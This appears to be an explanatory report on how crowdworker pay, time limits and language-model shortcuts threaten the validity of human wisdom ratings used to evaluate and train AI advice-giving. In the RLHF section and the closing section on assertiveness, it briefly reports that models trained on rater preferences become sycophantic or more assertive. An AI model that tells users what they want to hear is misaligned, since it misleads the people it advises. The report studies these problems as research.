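# Crowdworker pay, time pressure and language-model use as threats to wisdom ratings

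## How wisdom ratings are collected and what they are meant to measure

A wisdom rating is a person's judgment, given as a score or a choice, of how wise a piece of advice or reasoning is. Psychologists have collected such ratings since the late 1980s to study wisdom in people. Researchers and AI developers now collect these or similar ratings to find out whether a language model gives good advice and to train models to give better advice. Many of the raters are crowdworkers, people who find short paid tasks through an online platform. Their pay per task, the time they have for it and whether they hand the work to a language model can all change what a score means. Judging the damage requires some idea of what a sound rating would look like, which researchers do not agree on.

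### One rating from start to finish

Collecting a wisdom rating starts with a problem someone faces. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) used twenty dilemmas from The Ethicist, the New York Times column in which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' moral questions. One dilemma was about moving other people's unattended beach gear, and a more painful one was about infidelity.

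Two pieces of advice followed the dilemma. One was Appiah's published answer, and the other came from GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The researchers, from the Wharton School, gave GPT-4 the dilemma and one sample of Appiah's writing so that the two answers would be similar in style. They chose only dilemmas that the newspaper had printed after the model's release, so Appiah's answers could not have been in its training data.

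The rater then reads the dilemma and the advice, without any label showing who wrote it, and judges the quality named in the instructions. Here that quality was usefulness, and the instructions did not use the word "wise". Some raters saw one answer at a time and scored it from 1 (not useful at all) to 7 (extremely useful). Others saw both answers in random order and had to pick the more useful one. A scale can show that both answers are poor, which a forced choice cannot. But a forced choice doesn't require raters to decide what a 5 means, and it tends to detect differences too small to change a rating by a whole point.

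One person's opinion is noisy, so the requester (whoever commissions the ratings) pools several. The simplest way is to average the scores or count the choices. Meincke and colleagues fitted a regression that allowed for raters who consistently favour one source and for dilemmas on which one source happens to do better, so that neither would distort the overall result.

The pooled result can serve as an evaluation: model A's advice beat model B's in so many per cent of comparisons. It can also serve as training data. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer fits a second model, the reward model, which assigns every reply a number r. The fitting makes those numbers predict the raters' choices through the formula

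P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If two replies have equal r, each has a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. If A's r is one point higher, its chance is about 73 per cent. The developer then trains the language model to produce replies that earn a high r. The formula has no term for wisdom, so if raters choose longer replies, length raises r and the trained model writes longer replies. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026) cite earlier research that traces sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear, to human evaluators who preferred responses matching their own views.

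### Agreement and validity

Researchers commonly check pooled ratings by measuring inter-rater agreement, which is how often different raters give an item the same score, or how close their scores are. Ratings can have high agreement but little validity, which is the extent to which they measure what they are meant to measure.

In a simple model, each score is the sum of the advice's wisdom, the effect of a surface cue, and noise. A surface cue is a feature that a reader notices at a glance, such as length, confidence or polish, and may use as a stand-in for quality. In this model, the cue affects every rater equally, while the noise varies with the rater and the moment. Averaging over many raters therefore shrinks the noise towards zero but does not reduce the effect of the cue.

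In this model, a score is the sum of actual wisdom, a surface cue that raters share and noise specific to each rater. These parts vary independently, with variances W, C and N. The correlation between two raters is then (W + C) / (W + C + N), and the correlation between one rater's scores and actual wisdom is √(W / (W + C + N)). With all three variances set to 1 for illustration, two raters correlate at 0.67 and each rater's scores correlate with wisdom at 0.58. Removing the surface cue lowers the correlation between raters to 0.50 but raises the correlation with wisdom to 0.71, so a requester who looked only at agreement would think the ratings had got worse.

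In many labelling jobs, a requester can check workers' accuracy with gold questions, which are tasks whose answers the requester already knows. A batch of photographs can include a few of these to catch workers who label a dog as a cat. Advice on whether to leave a marriage has no known correct answer. Its consequences may take years to appear, and even then nobody sees how the other choice would have turned out. Kumar and colleagues asked raters to imagine someone following each piece of advice over the next few months. This is a sensible instruction, but it produces forecasts, and the researchers did not follow anyone to check them.

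The requester also has trouble telling a careful score from a careless one. Two thoughtful people can weigh loyalty against honesty differently and so prefer different advice, so an unusual score doesn't show how much effort the rater made. Meanwhile, a rater who is satisficing (giving the first answer that seems acceptable instead of working out the best one) may pick the longer reply every time and produce consistent ratings. Requesters therefore rely on crude signs such as speed. The Wharton team discarded every response that arrived less than 20 seconds after the dilemma appeared. That removed 16 of 533 responses from paid online participants, 46 of 309 from MBA students who had volunteered, and none from a panel of ethics experts. The rule catches people who answer too quickly to have read the text, but it misses anyone who reads the first lines, waits and guesses.

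### Trained raters and the Berlin wisdom paradigm

Baltes and Staudinger, with colleagues at the Max Planck Institute in Berlin, developed a procedure now known as the Berlin wisdom paradigm, which trains raters before they score anything. Their paper *Wisdom* (2000) nevertheless lists among the traditional properties of wisdom that it is hard to achieve and to specify but easy to recognise when somebody shows it. If that is right, untrained readers may be able to judge wisdom without an answer key.

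The *Manual for the Assessment of Wisdom-Related Knowledge* (Staudinger, Smith and Baltes, 1994) starts from the dictionary definition of wisdom as good judgment and advice about important but uncertain questions of life. It narrows this to expert knowledge of the "fundamental pragmatics of life", meaning how people develop, what they owe each other, how their lives differ and what nobody can foresee. Participants read a short problem about a fictitious person. In one, Joyce, a 60-year-old widow, has just opened her own business when she learns that her son has been left to care for two small children. Participants say aloud every thought they have about what Joyce should do and consider, and the interviewer speaks only if they are silent for ten seconds. Raters then score the transcript from 1 to 7 on each of five criteria by comparing it with an ideal response, and a response counts as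 wise only if it scores high on all five.

The table lists the criteria, with the correlations between pairs of raters. The correlations come from *How to measure wisdom* (Glück, König and colleagues, 2013), which used the method in Austria.

| Criterion | What the rater looks for | Correlation between two raters |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | Knowledge of human nature, relationships and life's course | 0.68 |
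| Procedural knowledge | Strategies for handling decisions and conflicts and for giving advice | 0.72 |
| Life-span contextualism | Attention to the person's age, circumstances and history | 0.47 |
| Value relativism | Acceptance that people's values and priorities differ | 0.61 |
| Uncertainty | Awareness of what no one can know, and ways of dealing with it | 0.53 |

Raters trained under the manual first learn about typical rating errors and practise using the seven-point scale and comparing a text with an ideal. They then study one criterion, discuss what an ideal response to it would contain, score sample transcripts and calibrate their scores against each other. Glück and colleagues assigned two trained students to each criterion, ten in all, for a payment of €300. *Thin-Slice Measurement of Wisdom*, which reports training Chinese graduate students with the same manual, explains that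 each rater handles a single criterion to prevent a halo effect, in which a good impression on one criterion raises the scores on the others.

Baltes and Staudinger write that many people can reach a high consensus after some training. In their Austrian study, Glück and colleagues found lower agreement than earlier studies had, and suspected that students, even carefully trained ones, make poorer raters than middle-aged academics. Pooling the ratings helped, and the total over all ten had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.85. Alpha measures how consistently a set of scores rises and falls together, and its maximum is 1. A related method did somewhat better. For *Resting state default mode network is associated with wise advising*, two raters practised on sample transcripts until they agreed, then scored people's advice for humility about one's own knowledge, flexibility and perspective-taking. Their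 averaged scores had intraclass correlations, another index of agreement, between 0.63 and 0.92. This agreement is partly a product of the training, and it shows that the two raters learned to apply the same standard.

Glück and colleagues gathered separate evidence on whether the standard is the right one. They invited the public to nominate wise people and compared 47 nominees with 47 others of similar age and gender. The nominees averaged 3.17 on the Berlin measure and the others 2.62, but the gap fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057) once the researchers took education and vocabulary into account. The Berlin measure is the most careful rating procedure in the field, yet its scores correlated at only 0.23 to 0.30 with the three established wisdom questionnaires to which the researchers compared it, and it shared no more than about 9 per cent of its variance with any of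 them. The questionnaires are doubtful too, since they ask people to describe their own wisdom, and wise people may be slow to claim it. Baltes and Staudinger concede that wisdom is more than any single empirical method can capture.

The sociologist Monika Ardelt, whom Glück and colleagues cite, argues that intelligent people may respond wisely to a fictitious problem and act far less wisely in their own lives. This long-standing objection matters less for AI advice, because the advice is all the language model provides. A different worry is that texts score higher under the criteria if they raise uncertainty and differences in values, which a fluent writer, human or machine, can learn to do without having thought about the case.

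### Online panels and loosely defined experts

Recent comparisons of AI and human advice mostly do without rater training. They ask people for their own opinion.

The Wharton pilot used three panels: 17 of the 18 ethics experts it recruited (13 academics, four pastors and a rabbi), 69 MBA students, and 100 participants from Prolific, an online platform for recruiting research participants. GPT-4 and Appiah received similar ratings on the seven-point scale, with an estimated difference of 0.11 points in GPT-4's favour (confidence interval −0.26 to 0.48). When raters had to choose between the two, they chose GPT-4 in 57 per cent of cases. Most of that preference came from the Prolific participants, who chose GPT-4 in 59.6 per cent of cases, while the MBA students were almost evenly split at 51.3 per cent. The experts chose GPT-4 in 55.5 per cent of cases, but only eleven of them took part in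 the forced choice, and the result is compatible with a clear preference in either direction. This is too little evidence to conclude that specialists cannot tell good ethical advice from very good advice.

A second experiment, with 642 Prolific participants, bears more directly on validity. One group saw both answers with their true authors named and chose GPT-4's in 46.8 per cent of cases. Another group saw the same answers unlabelled and chose GPT-4's in 53.7 per cent. Not a word of the advice had changed, so the label alone moved preference by about seven points. (The planned attention checks after each dilemma never ran, because of a programming error, which probably added noise.)

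Hiding the label removes that influence but not others. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that their raters judged the substance of the advice and the quality of the writing together. Terwiesch told Knowledge at Wharton, the school's magazine, that Appiah himself attributed the result to the model's persuasiveness and to a "cultural average" it had learned through broad training. If that explanation is right, the raters rewarded smooth, familiar advice. Such advice may also have been wise, but the scores cannot show whether it was.

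For *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar and colleagues drew 50 posts from r/getdisciplined, a Reddit forum where people ask for help with their habits. For each post they collected the top-voted comment, a comment at the 90th percentile of votes, and replies from two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-5. They recruited 161 raters through Prolific who reported working as teachers, career coaches, therapists, personal trainers, human-resources staff or in similar jobs. They call these raters experts but acknowledge that they "may not technically be". Each rater took two posts and scored the four unlabelled replies to each on six statements, covering likely effectiveness, clarity, support, fit to the person, eagerness to please, and whether the rater would return to this adviser. The rater then ranked the four replies twice, once for overall effectiveness and once for long-term benefit. Each of the 200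 replies was therefore rated by about six people on average.

Both models beat both Reddit comments in the ratings and in the rankings. GPT-4o scored slightly above the newer GPT-5 on nearly every statement. The two models tied on overall effectiveness, and GPT-4o's lead on long-term benefit was not statistically significant, although the paper's discussion treats it as a real preference. The body of the paper reports averages and standard errors, but not how closely the raters of any one reply agreed. A larger limitation, which Kumar and colleagues acknowledge, is that they measured perceived quality, using statements they wrote themselves for lack of a validated scale, and have no data on whether the advice would have helped.

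Their follow-up study bears on whether such scores can be read as wisdom ratings. A language model revised each top Reddit comment in two ways. For one version it found and filled gaps in the comment, and for the other it worked from criticisms that raters in the first study had written. The gap-filling version averaged 317 words, against 113 for the original comments, and 49 new raters ranked it best overall among four edited replies. The criticism-based version averaged 120 words and came last. When the same raters considered long-term benefit, an edited GPT-4o reply came first and the criticism-based version again came last. The versions differed in more than length, so the study cannot show that length decided the ranking. It does show that raters' rankings can differ from their stated wishes, and that changing the question can change which reply ranks first.

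Professionals' ratings may also depend on who they think wrote the advice. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, licensed clinicians in Sweden read psychological advice from a newspaper column and from GPT-4 without knowing which was which. They could not identify the source, but they gave higher marks for scientific quality and empathy to whatever they believed an expert had written. The study does not show whether this belief raised the marks or whether good advice led clinicians to think an expert had written it.

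Berlin raters judge how closely a text meets a standard written by psychologists, while online panel members report what they find useful or effective. Panel ratings are therefore more useful to a developer who wants to know what users will like. They measure wisdom only indirectly, because neither the Wharton team nor Kumar and colleagues asked about it. Sound advice in difficult matters of life is, however, close to the manual's starting definition of wisdom. Panel ratings also depend more on the individual rater, including how much effort he or she makes, because panel members receive no training or shared criteria.

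### Who does the rating now

Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace launched in 2005, was the best-known source of such labour for about two decades. Requesters posted small jobs, such as labelling images, transcribing audio or answering surveys, and workers did them for a few cents each. Amazon's documentation claimed more than 500,000 workers in 190 countries, though The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) notes that the count was not recent. Mechanical Turk stopped taking new customers on 30 July 2026, according to its homepage, and in August Amazon announced that the service would close permanently on 30 September. TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026) reports that Amazon gave no specific reason. Krista Pawloski, a worker and organiser with the advocacy group Turkopticon, described years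 of decline in which Amazon invested little and workers left for rival platforms.

Two kinds of supplier now dominate this market. Prolific serves academic researchers, who can filter its participants by self-reported occupation and past record. Kumar and colleagues, for example, admitted only people with at least 50 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 95 per cent. Firms such as Mercor and Scale AI, which runs the platform Outlier, recruit contractors to produce and judge training data for AI developers. The Next Web describes a shift from jobs paying a few cents to curated workforces and expert annotation.

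Much of the older research on how crowdworkers respond to pay and pressure comes from Mechanical Turk, usually from tasks much simpler than judging advice. Its findings apply to wisdom ratings only to the extent that the conditions are similar. Some conditions are the same. The Prolific participants in the Wharton pilot received a fixed sum for the whole survey, however long they spent on it, and nobody could check their answers against a key. But the workforce is different, and because Mechanical Turk is closing, researchers are losing the chance to repeat the old experiments with the original participants.

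## How pay per task shapes the care a rater takes

Many online raters earn a piece rate, a fixed fee for each completed task. A rater who receives 50 cents for comparing two answers to a dilemma earns $6 an hour by spending five minutes on each comparison and $30 an hour by spending one. Whether a higher fee makes raters think longer depends largely on what they can do with the time they save by hurrying.

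### A model of the time spent on one item

Suppose a rater cares only about money and must choose how many minutes, t, to spend on an item. The requester pays a fee, w, if it accepts the work, and the chance of acceptance, a(t), rises with the time spent. Finding the task, loading the page and reading the instructions take another s minutes per item.

If tasks are plentiful, the rater can spend every minute saved on another item at the same fee. The aim is then the highest income per minute:

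w·a(t) / (t + s).

The fee multiplies the whole expression, so doubling it doubles the income from every possible t and leaves the best t unchanged. Higher pay alone therefore doesn't lead the rater to spend more time on a task.

If tasks are scarce, perhaps because the requester allows each person only one, the minutes saved go to something else, worth c each. The rater then maximises

w·a(t) − c·t

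and should continue for as long as one more minute adds more than c to the expected payment. A higher fee makes any improvement in the chance of acceptance worth more, so the rater takes longer.

Suppose the chance of acceptance after t minutes is a(t) = 1 − e^(−t/2), which gives 39 per cent after one minute, 63 per cent after two and 92 per cent after five. Let the overhead s be one minute and the value of a minute c be $0.20, or $12 an hour. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (Huang, Fleisig and Klein, 2023) reports $12 as the median of the lowest hourly rates that surveyed Mechanical Turk workers said they would accept. The best time t solves e^(t/2) = 1 + t/2 + s/2 when tasks are plentiful, and is 2·ln(w/(2c)) when they are scarce.

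| | Fee of $1 | Fee of $4 |
|---|---|---|
| Plentiful tasks: best time | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Plentiful tasks: chance of acceptance | 58% | 58% |
| Scarce tasks: best time | 1.8 minutes | 4.6 minutes |
| Scarce tasks: chance of acceptance | 60% | 90% |

When tasks are plentiful, the value of a rater's minute rises in proportion to the fee, because the rater can spend a saved minute on another task at the same pay. If tasks are scarce, that value depends on the rater's other options, which the requester's fee does not change.

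Reducing the overhead between items makes hurrying more profitable, which designers of rating software may not expect. If the next item appears almost at once, so that s falls from one minute to six seconds, the best time to spend on each item when tasks are plentiful drops from 1.7 minutes to 0.6.

The curve, the overhead and the value of a minute are all illustrative assumptions. The least realistic assumption is that more thought makes acceptance more likely, because a requester collecting ratings of advice can check little beyond the time taken. Under a rule like the Wharton team's 20-second minimum, the chance of acceptance jumps from zero to nearly one at 20 seconds and stays there, so a rater who cares only about money stops just after 20 seconds at any fee that makes the task worth doing. Workers told Huang and colleagues that they often wait out minimum times while doing other things.

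Most people also care about things other than money. *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Suri and colleagues, 2015) proposes a similar model, in which someone who enjoys the task or likes to do a job well can benefit from doing good work, apart from the pay. Such a rater keeps thinking even when further thought earns no more money. This may happen more often with a stranger's marital crisis than with a page of spelling mistakes, which is one reason to interpret the experiments that follow with caution.

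### Experiments on pay and quality

Mason and Watts (2009) varied what they paid Mechanical Turk workers to put images in order and to find words in a jumble of letters. Better-paid workers chose to complete more tasks but did not do them any better. The model implies this result when tasks are plentiful. The result also fits Mason and Watts's own explanation, anchoring, in which workers on higher pay came to think the work was worth more and so felt no better rewarded than the others.

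Ho and colleagues, also using Mechanical Turk, came to a different conclusion. In their first experiment, 1,000 workers each proofread an article of 500 to 700 words with 20 inserted spelling errors. All had accepted the job for $0.50. Some then learned that they would get another $1 whatever they did, others that they would get it if they found 75 per cent of the errors that other workers found, and a control group heard nothing about a bonus. Either bonus led workers to find about 1.3 more errors on average than the control group. Average total pay was $0.97 per worker with the conditional bonus and $1.50 with the guaranteed one.

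The researchers also told half of the workers that finding a single error would guarantee their basic payment. Among workers offered no bonus, those given this guarantee found 1.5 fewer errors than those who weren't. On Mechanical Turk, a requester who rejects work pays nothing for it, and the rejection lowers the worker's approval rating, which other requesters use to screen workers. Ho and colleagues conclude that workers treat even a flat fee as depending on quality, because they fear rejection.

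A second experiment tested flat pay more cleanly. The researchers recruited a pool of workers, randomly assigned 800 of them to four payment schemes, and showed each person only one version of the job, so the better-paid version could not simply have attracted better workers. The job was to say whether the two pictures in each of 20 pairs were identical. Workers paid $1.50 got significantly more pairs right than workers paid $0.50.

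A difference in design could reconcile these findings with those of Mason and Watts. Mason and Watts let people choose how many tasks to do. Ho and colleagues did not allow anyone to do the same type of task twice, so tasks were scarce and workers could not earn a second fee from them by hurrying. Ho and colleagues explain the disagreement differently. They write that in earlier studies the tasks were easy enough to do well for little money, or the instructions specified how much effort would be enough. A direct test would vary the supply of tasks and the fee together, but no experiment described here did so.

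The size of a bonus also matters. In another proofreading experiment, workers found on average 1.4 more errors for every extra dollar of bonus, but a five-cent bonus had almost no effect. Ho and colleagues use this result to explain two earlier failures to find an effect. One team had offered a bonus of three cents on a fee of 30 cents, which was too little to notice. Another had compared bonuses of between 4 and 32 cents on a fee of one cent. Even the smallest of these was so large relative to the fee that workers may already have been doing their best.

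Bonuses made no clear difference in two other tasks. People who transcribed handwriting already got 95 per cent of the words right, so they had little room to improve. People who transcribed heavily accented speech got only 75 per cent right, and a bonus did not help them, apparently because they could not make out the rest even with more effort. Ho and colleagues call a task effort-responsive if more effort produces better work. Each extra minute that proofreaders in the control group spent was associated with 0.42 more errors found. Time and quality were not significantly related in the transcription tasks. The researchers therefore advise requesters to run a small pilot and plot time against quality before they pay for performance.

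Drawing that plot for advice requires a measure of quality. A requester could use scores from trained Berlin raters, but the plot would then show only whether slower raters come closer to the Berlin criteria. Effort probably improves judgments of advice up to a point, since a rater who has skimmed a reply cannot notice what it overlooks. Beyond that point, extra effort may help no more than it did with the accented speech if the rater lacks life experience.

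The effect of extra pay also depends on how the instructions are worded. Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, asked 307 people on Prolific whether the building entrances in 100 photographs were barrier-free. Some received detailed rules (no steps, a doorstep of at most two centimetres, a handrail on every ramp), some received incomplete rules, and the rest received only a general standard, that a wheelchair user must be able to enter without help. Half of each group could earn a £3 bonus on top of the £4.50 base payment if at least eight of ten randomly chosen answers were correct.

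The bonus raised overall accuracy from 78.2 to 80.1 per cent, but the increase was statistically significant only among people with the full rules. The rules had a much larger effect, with accuracy at 85.6 per cent under the full rules and 74.9 per cent under the general standard. People who had both the rules and the bonus took the longest, at 3.4 seconds per picture, about a third longer than those with neither. Rewarding accuracy therefore went with slower work, consistent with the model, but the extra time reliably improved accuracy only when people knew what to look for.

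Part of that gap comes from the way Laux and colleagues defined a correct answer. One of the researchers had labelled the pictures according to the full rules, so participants given the general standard lost marks for breaking rules they had never seen. However hard they tried, they could not have known that a ramp without a handrail did not count. Raters of advice are usually in a similar position. "How useful is this?" is a general standard, and paying people more to answer it will not bring them closer to a conception of wisdom that the requester has not explained. The Berlin manual, with its five criteria and practice sessions, is closer to a set of rules.

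There is less evidence from tasks that resemble rating, and it is more mixed. Search companies and researchers pay people to judge how well a document answers a query. A review of these relevance judgments, *Creation of Reliable Relevance Judgments in Information Retrieval Systems Evaluation Experimentation*, cites one researcher who found that higher pay improved quality and another team who found that it changed only the time taken. *Effects of pay rate and instructions on attrition in crowdsourcing research* reports an experiment on Prolific with pay between $7.25 an hour and twice that. Better-paid participants dropped out less and performed more accurately, but the task was a simple behavioural one with right and wrong responses. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) reports an experiment that used preference judgments between language-model replies.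 Researchers recruited 90 annotators on Prolific and offered a bonus for answering every gold question correctly, which tests a scoring rule more than a level of pay.

Surveys are the closest task to wisdom ratings because both ask for opinions. According to *Systems Perspective of Amazon Mechanical Turk for Organizational Research*, a review of the platform, pay does not generally affect the internal consistency of survey answers, meaning how well one person's answers to related questions fit together. This is weak evidence that low pay doesn't reduce care, since careless answers can be consistent too. *Pay rates and subject performance in social science experiments* notes that the studies in which pay improved performance all relied on objective checks, which most social science tasks lack. Wisdom ratings lack them too. The experiments therefore support only the claim that higher pay can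 increase effort when tasks are scarce, when effort improves the work, and when workers believe that somebody will notice.

In *Frustration and ennui among Amazon MTurk workers*, one respondent explained that people try to make each job pay "a decent hourly" rate, so they rush through an underpaid job and take care over a generous one. A worker aiming for $12 an hour would spend two and a half minutes on a 50-cent task and five minutes on a $1 task, even if the supply of tasks were endless. This habit, which the model leaves out, is a reason to expect some benefit from higher fees where the model implies none. However, the evidence is workers' own reports, and they have an interest in higher pay.

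Some researchers have set their fees to discourage rushing. One project described in *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) paid $6.25 for labelling a batch of 40 tweets. The job was designed to take no more than 15 minutes, so that labellers would earn at least $25 an hour and feel less pressure to hurry. But because the fee was fixed, labellers could still earn more per hour by rushing, and one who finished in five minutes would have made $75 an hour.

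### What raters earn now

These experiments mostly paid a few dollars or less. Huang and colleagues cite earlier research that put the median wage on Mechanical Turk at $1.77 an hour and the mean at $3.13. The firms that now recruit contractors for AI developers advertise much higher pay. Mercor told CBS News (*Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs*) that the jobs it recruits for pay an average of $105 an hour. Generalists, who review search output and look for errors, get $50. The listing closest to a request for wisdom ratings offered people with expertise in psychiatry up to $350 for work that included judging model outputs and helping to shape how AI reasons about mental health.

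Pay rates vary widely by country and credentials. The Yale researcher Julián Posada has spent years interviewing people who do this work, and his *Data Work and Platform Extractivism* (2026) draws on 38 interviews, most of them with people in Venezuela. In November 2026 he compared the rates on Scale AI's platform Outlier in an essay for Rest of World, a magazine about technology outside the West. The figures from that essay, as reported by Infobae, appear below beside Mercor's. PYMNTS, citing a Bloomberg report, describes an advert that offered civil rights attorneys up to $400 an hour.

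| Work | Advertised hourly pay | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Civil rights attorneys | up to $400 | PYMNTS |
| Mercor, psychiatry | up to $350 | CBS News |
| Outlier, doctors in the United States | up to $180 | Infobae |
| Mercor, average | $105 | CBS News |
| Mercor, generalists | $50 | CBS News |
| Outlier, Swahili work in Tanzania | up to $12.50 | Infobae |
| Outlier, Tagalog work in the Philippines | up to $7.50 | Infobae |

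The American doctors design complex cardiac cases and check AI-generated reports as well as ranking replies, so Cook overstates the similarity in *Scale AI platform offers US doctors up to $180 an hour* by describing them and the Tagalog speakers as doing the same work. The pay gap between the two groups reflects differences in country, training and task.

A rater's potential earnings elsewhere matter when a requester sets one fee for a worldwide panel. In the model with scarce tasks, a $4 fee buys 4.6 minutes from a rater whose time is worth $12 an hour. To get the same 4.6 minutes, the requester would have to pay $60 to a doctor who could earn $180 an hour elsewhere, but only $2.50 to someone who could earn $7.50 an hour. A uniform fee therefore buys different amounts of care in different places, and the least from people who could earn the most elsewhere.

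Mercor pays its contractors, some 30,000 of them, by the hour, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). Hourly pay removes the reward for rushing and may reward working slowly, so clients limit the time they will pay for. An hourly rate with a strict limit is close to a piece rate. If a job pays $50 an hour and allows 12 minutes per task, with nothing for overruns, a contractor earns at most $10 per task and works unpaid beyond the limit. A contractor interviewed for Bianet's *Humans in the machine* said her client had drastically cut the time allowed per task and withheld pay for tasks that ran over. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, based on more than 50 interviews with contractors for Outlier and its competitors, also describes pay reductions for overtime.

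### Unpaid hours and withheld pay

Advertised rates leave out unpaid time. The effective rate is the money a worker receives divided by all the hours the job took, including training, waiting and rejected work. circe's essay *Training large language models on my loved ones' data* describes a friend, R, who wrote mathematics problems for Outlier at an advertised $50 an hour. Before he could start, he did two hours of unpaid onboarding. About half of the tasks he then received were reviews of other people's problems, which paid $25. If the language model solved his problem quickly, the platform judged the problem "too easy" and paid nothing, even if he had spent an hour on it.

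If R divided ten paid hours equally between writing and reviewing, he would have earned $375 for at least 12 hours' work, or about $31 an hour. An unpaid hour spent on problems that turned out too easy would bring that below $29. R is one person and his job was mathematics, so the figure does not generalise to people who judge advice. But unpaid training lowers hourly pay on any short project, most of all for those who work the fewest hours afterwards. This is a problem for wisdom ratings because training is the best-established way to improve the scores, and a requester who doesn't pay for it will lose the raters who value their time most.

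Platforms can also withhold money that a worker has already earned. Outlier's terms, as Cook reports them, allow the company to pause payments while it investigates a task, to withhold "some or all amounts accrued" if it finds a violation, and to close an account without notice. R lost his account this way, and the company told him it could not give details of the violation. According to Infobae, Posada observed that the same provisions appeared in the 2021 terms of Remotasks, the Scale AI platform that recruited in Venezuela, Kenya and other poorer countries. Hendrix (2026), in *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them*, describes a trend of gig-style terms reaching even doctors and lawyers.

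Courts are considering some of these practices. Infobae reports that Scale AI and other defendants agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims in California over unpaid wages and expenses. They deny breaking the law, and as of 17 November 2026 the judge had not ruled on final approval of the settlement. A Texas lawsuit alleges that Mercor misclassifies its experts as contractors, monitors their screens and deducted hours before paying them. Mercor has asked for individual arbitration, and the allegations remain unproven.

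Withholding pay can increase or reduce care, depending on why it is withheld. Ho and colleagues found that workers try harder when they expect a requester to reject poor work. But if payments fail for reasons unrelated to quality, the risk works like a pay cut. If a quarter of payments fail at random, a $4 fee is worth $3 on average, and in the model with scarce tasks the best time falls from 4.6 minutes to 4.0. With plentiful tasks the best time doesn't change, because the loss cancels just as the fee does. Workers are likely to see rejections of advice ratings as random, because the requester cannot point to a correct answer. Workers in the survey by Huang and colleagues preferred reliable, reasonable pay to uncertain, very high pay, and some said that a bonus motivates them only if they trust the requester to pay it.

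### Whom higher pay attracts

Pay also affects who takes part. *Evaluating Amazon's Mechanical Turk as a Tool for Experimental Behavioral Research* reports that an offer of $0.25 for a long learning experiment drew one participant in 12 hours. The review of relevance judgments reports that higher pay attracts more qualified workers, while low pay attracts more careless ones. In the Prolific experiment on dropout, higher pay led more people to finish. This matters for a long set of dilemmas because people who leave halfway may differ from those who stay.

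The stronger argument for high pay in wisdom ratings could be that it attracts better raters. If recognising wise advice depends on experience, getting a few extra minutes from an inexperienced rater will help less than recruiting an experienced one. Few therapists, pastors or experienced teachers will do the work for $10 an hour. Experts are available, since they now make up 30 per cent of participants on Prolific, according to PYMNTS. But neither the Austrian study nor the Wharton pilot settled whether people with expert credentials are better judges of advice.

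High pay also attracts people who want the money without doing the work. Huang and colleagues write that very high fees draw spammers, who take tasks so quickly that attentive workers have to hurry too. One worker told them that extremely high rates cause "rushing in order to complete as many as possible" before others finish the batch. In the model's terms, a high-paying batch makes tasks plentiful while it lasts, but workers who spend longer thinking complete fewer of them before it runs out. The evidence is modest, since it comes from free-text answers in a survey of Mechanical Turk workers, and the researchers discarded 59 of 207 responses as spam or incomplete. The review of relevance judgments also notes that high pay sometimes attracts unethical workers, and recommends strong quality control.

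Whether a higher fee encourages or discourages cheating depends on how well the requester checks the work. Suppose a cheat needs half a minute to guess, or to have a language model answer. If the requester accepts such work only 60 per cent of the time, the cheat gains $0.50 from a $1 task after subtracting the value of the time, and an honest rater who spends the most profitable amount of time gains about $0.23. At a fee of $4, the honest rater gains more, $2.68 against $2.30, because the better chance of acceptance is now worth the extra minutes. But if the requester accepts the cheat's work 90 per cent of the time, the cheat gains more at both fees, and the advantage grows from $0.57 to $0.82. Gold questions can lower the cheat's chance of acceptance, but they need known answers, which advice generally lacks, so raising the fee for rating advice without a better check mainly increases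 the gain from cheating.

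## What time limits do to a judgment of wisdom

Requesters can also limit how long a rater spends on an item. If a task closes after two minutes, a rater has to stop then, even if they would have spent the 4.6 minutes that the time-per-item model gives for a $4 task. Limits make costs predictable and stop people from billing for idle time, but they also affect how much of the advice a rater reads before scoring it.

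### From a full reading to a first impression

Adults read English non-fiction silently at roughly 240 words a minute. At that speed, a rater would need three and three-quarter minutes to read a 300-word dilemma and two 300-word replies once. A five-minute limit would leave 75 seconds to compare the replies, and a three-minute limit would leave 180 words unread. With four replies on the screen, as in the study by Kumar and colleagues, the same lengths would add up to 1,500 words and take more than six minutes to read.

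A rater who is short of time has to skip something, and may skip the dilemma because the questions are about the replies. But the dilemma contains the facts that show whether a reply suits this person. Advice to the widow Joyce to drop everything for her grandchildren may sound generous to someone who missed that she has just opened a business. A rater who skips the end of a reply can miss its qualifications. Omissions are the hardest fault to catch, since the rater must first work out what a good adviser would have raised and then notice that the reply never mentions it. Of the five Berlin criteria, skimming probably does the most harm to ratings of life-span contextualism and uncertainty, the two on which even trained raters with a full transcript agreed least.

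Time limits also change how raters decide. Jon Krosnick, a political psychologist, argued in 1991 that survey respondents satisfice, or settle for an adequate answer, more when a question is difficult, when they are less able to answer it and when they have little motivation to try. A short time limit makes the same question harder. The rater still has to answer, and can pick up surface cues within seconds. A hurried rater may sincerely feel that the more confident adviser is wiser.

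Confidence sways raters even in studies that did not set out to rush them. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking and colleagues (2023) generated language-model outputs that varied in assertiveness and complexity, then asked people to mark errors and rate the outputs' quality. Assertiveness distorted how people marked errors, and they preferred the more assertive outputs. People's preference scores reflected a wide range of faults but gave too little weight to factual mistakes and inconsistency. The researchers also found preliminary evidence that training a model on such scores makes it more assertive.

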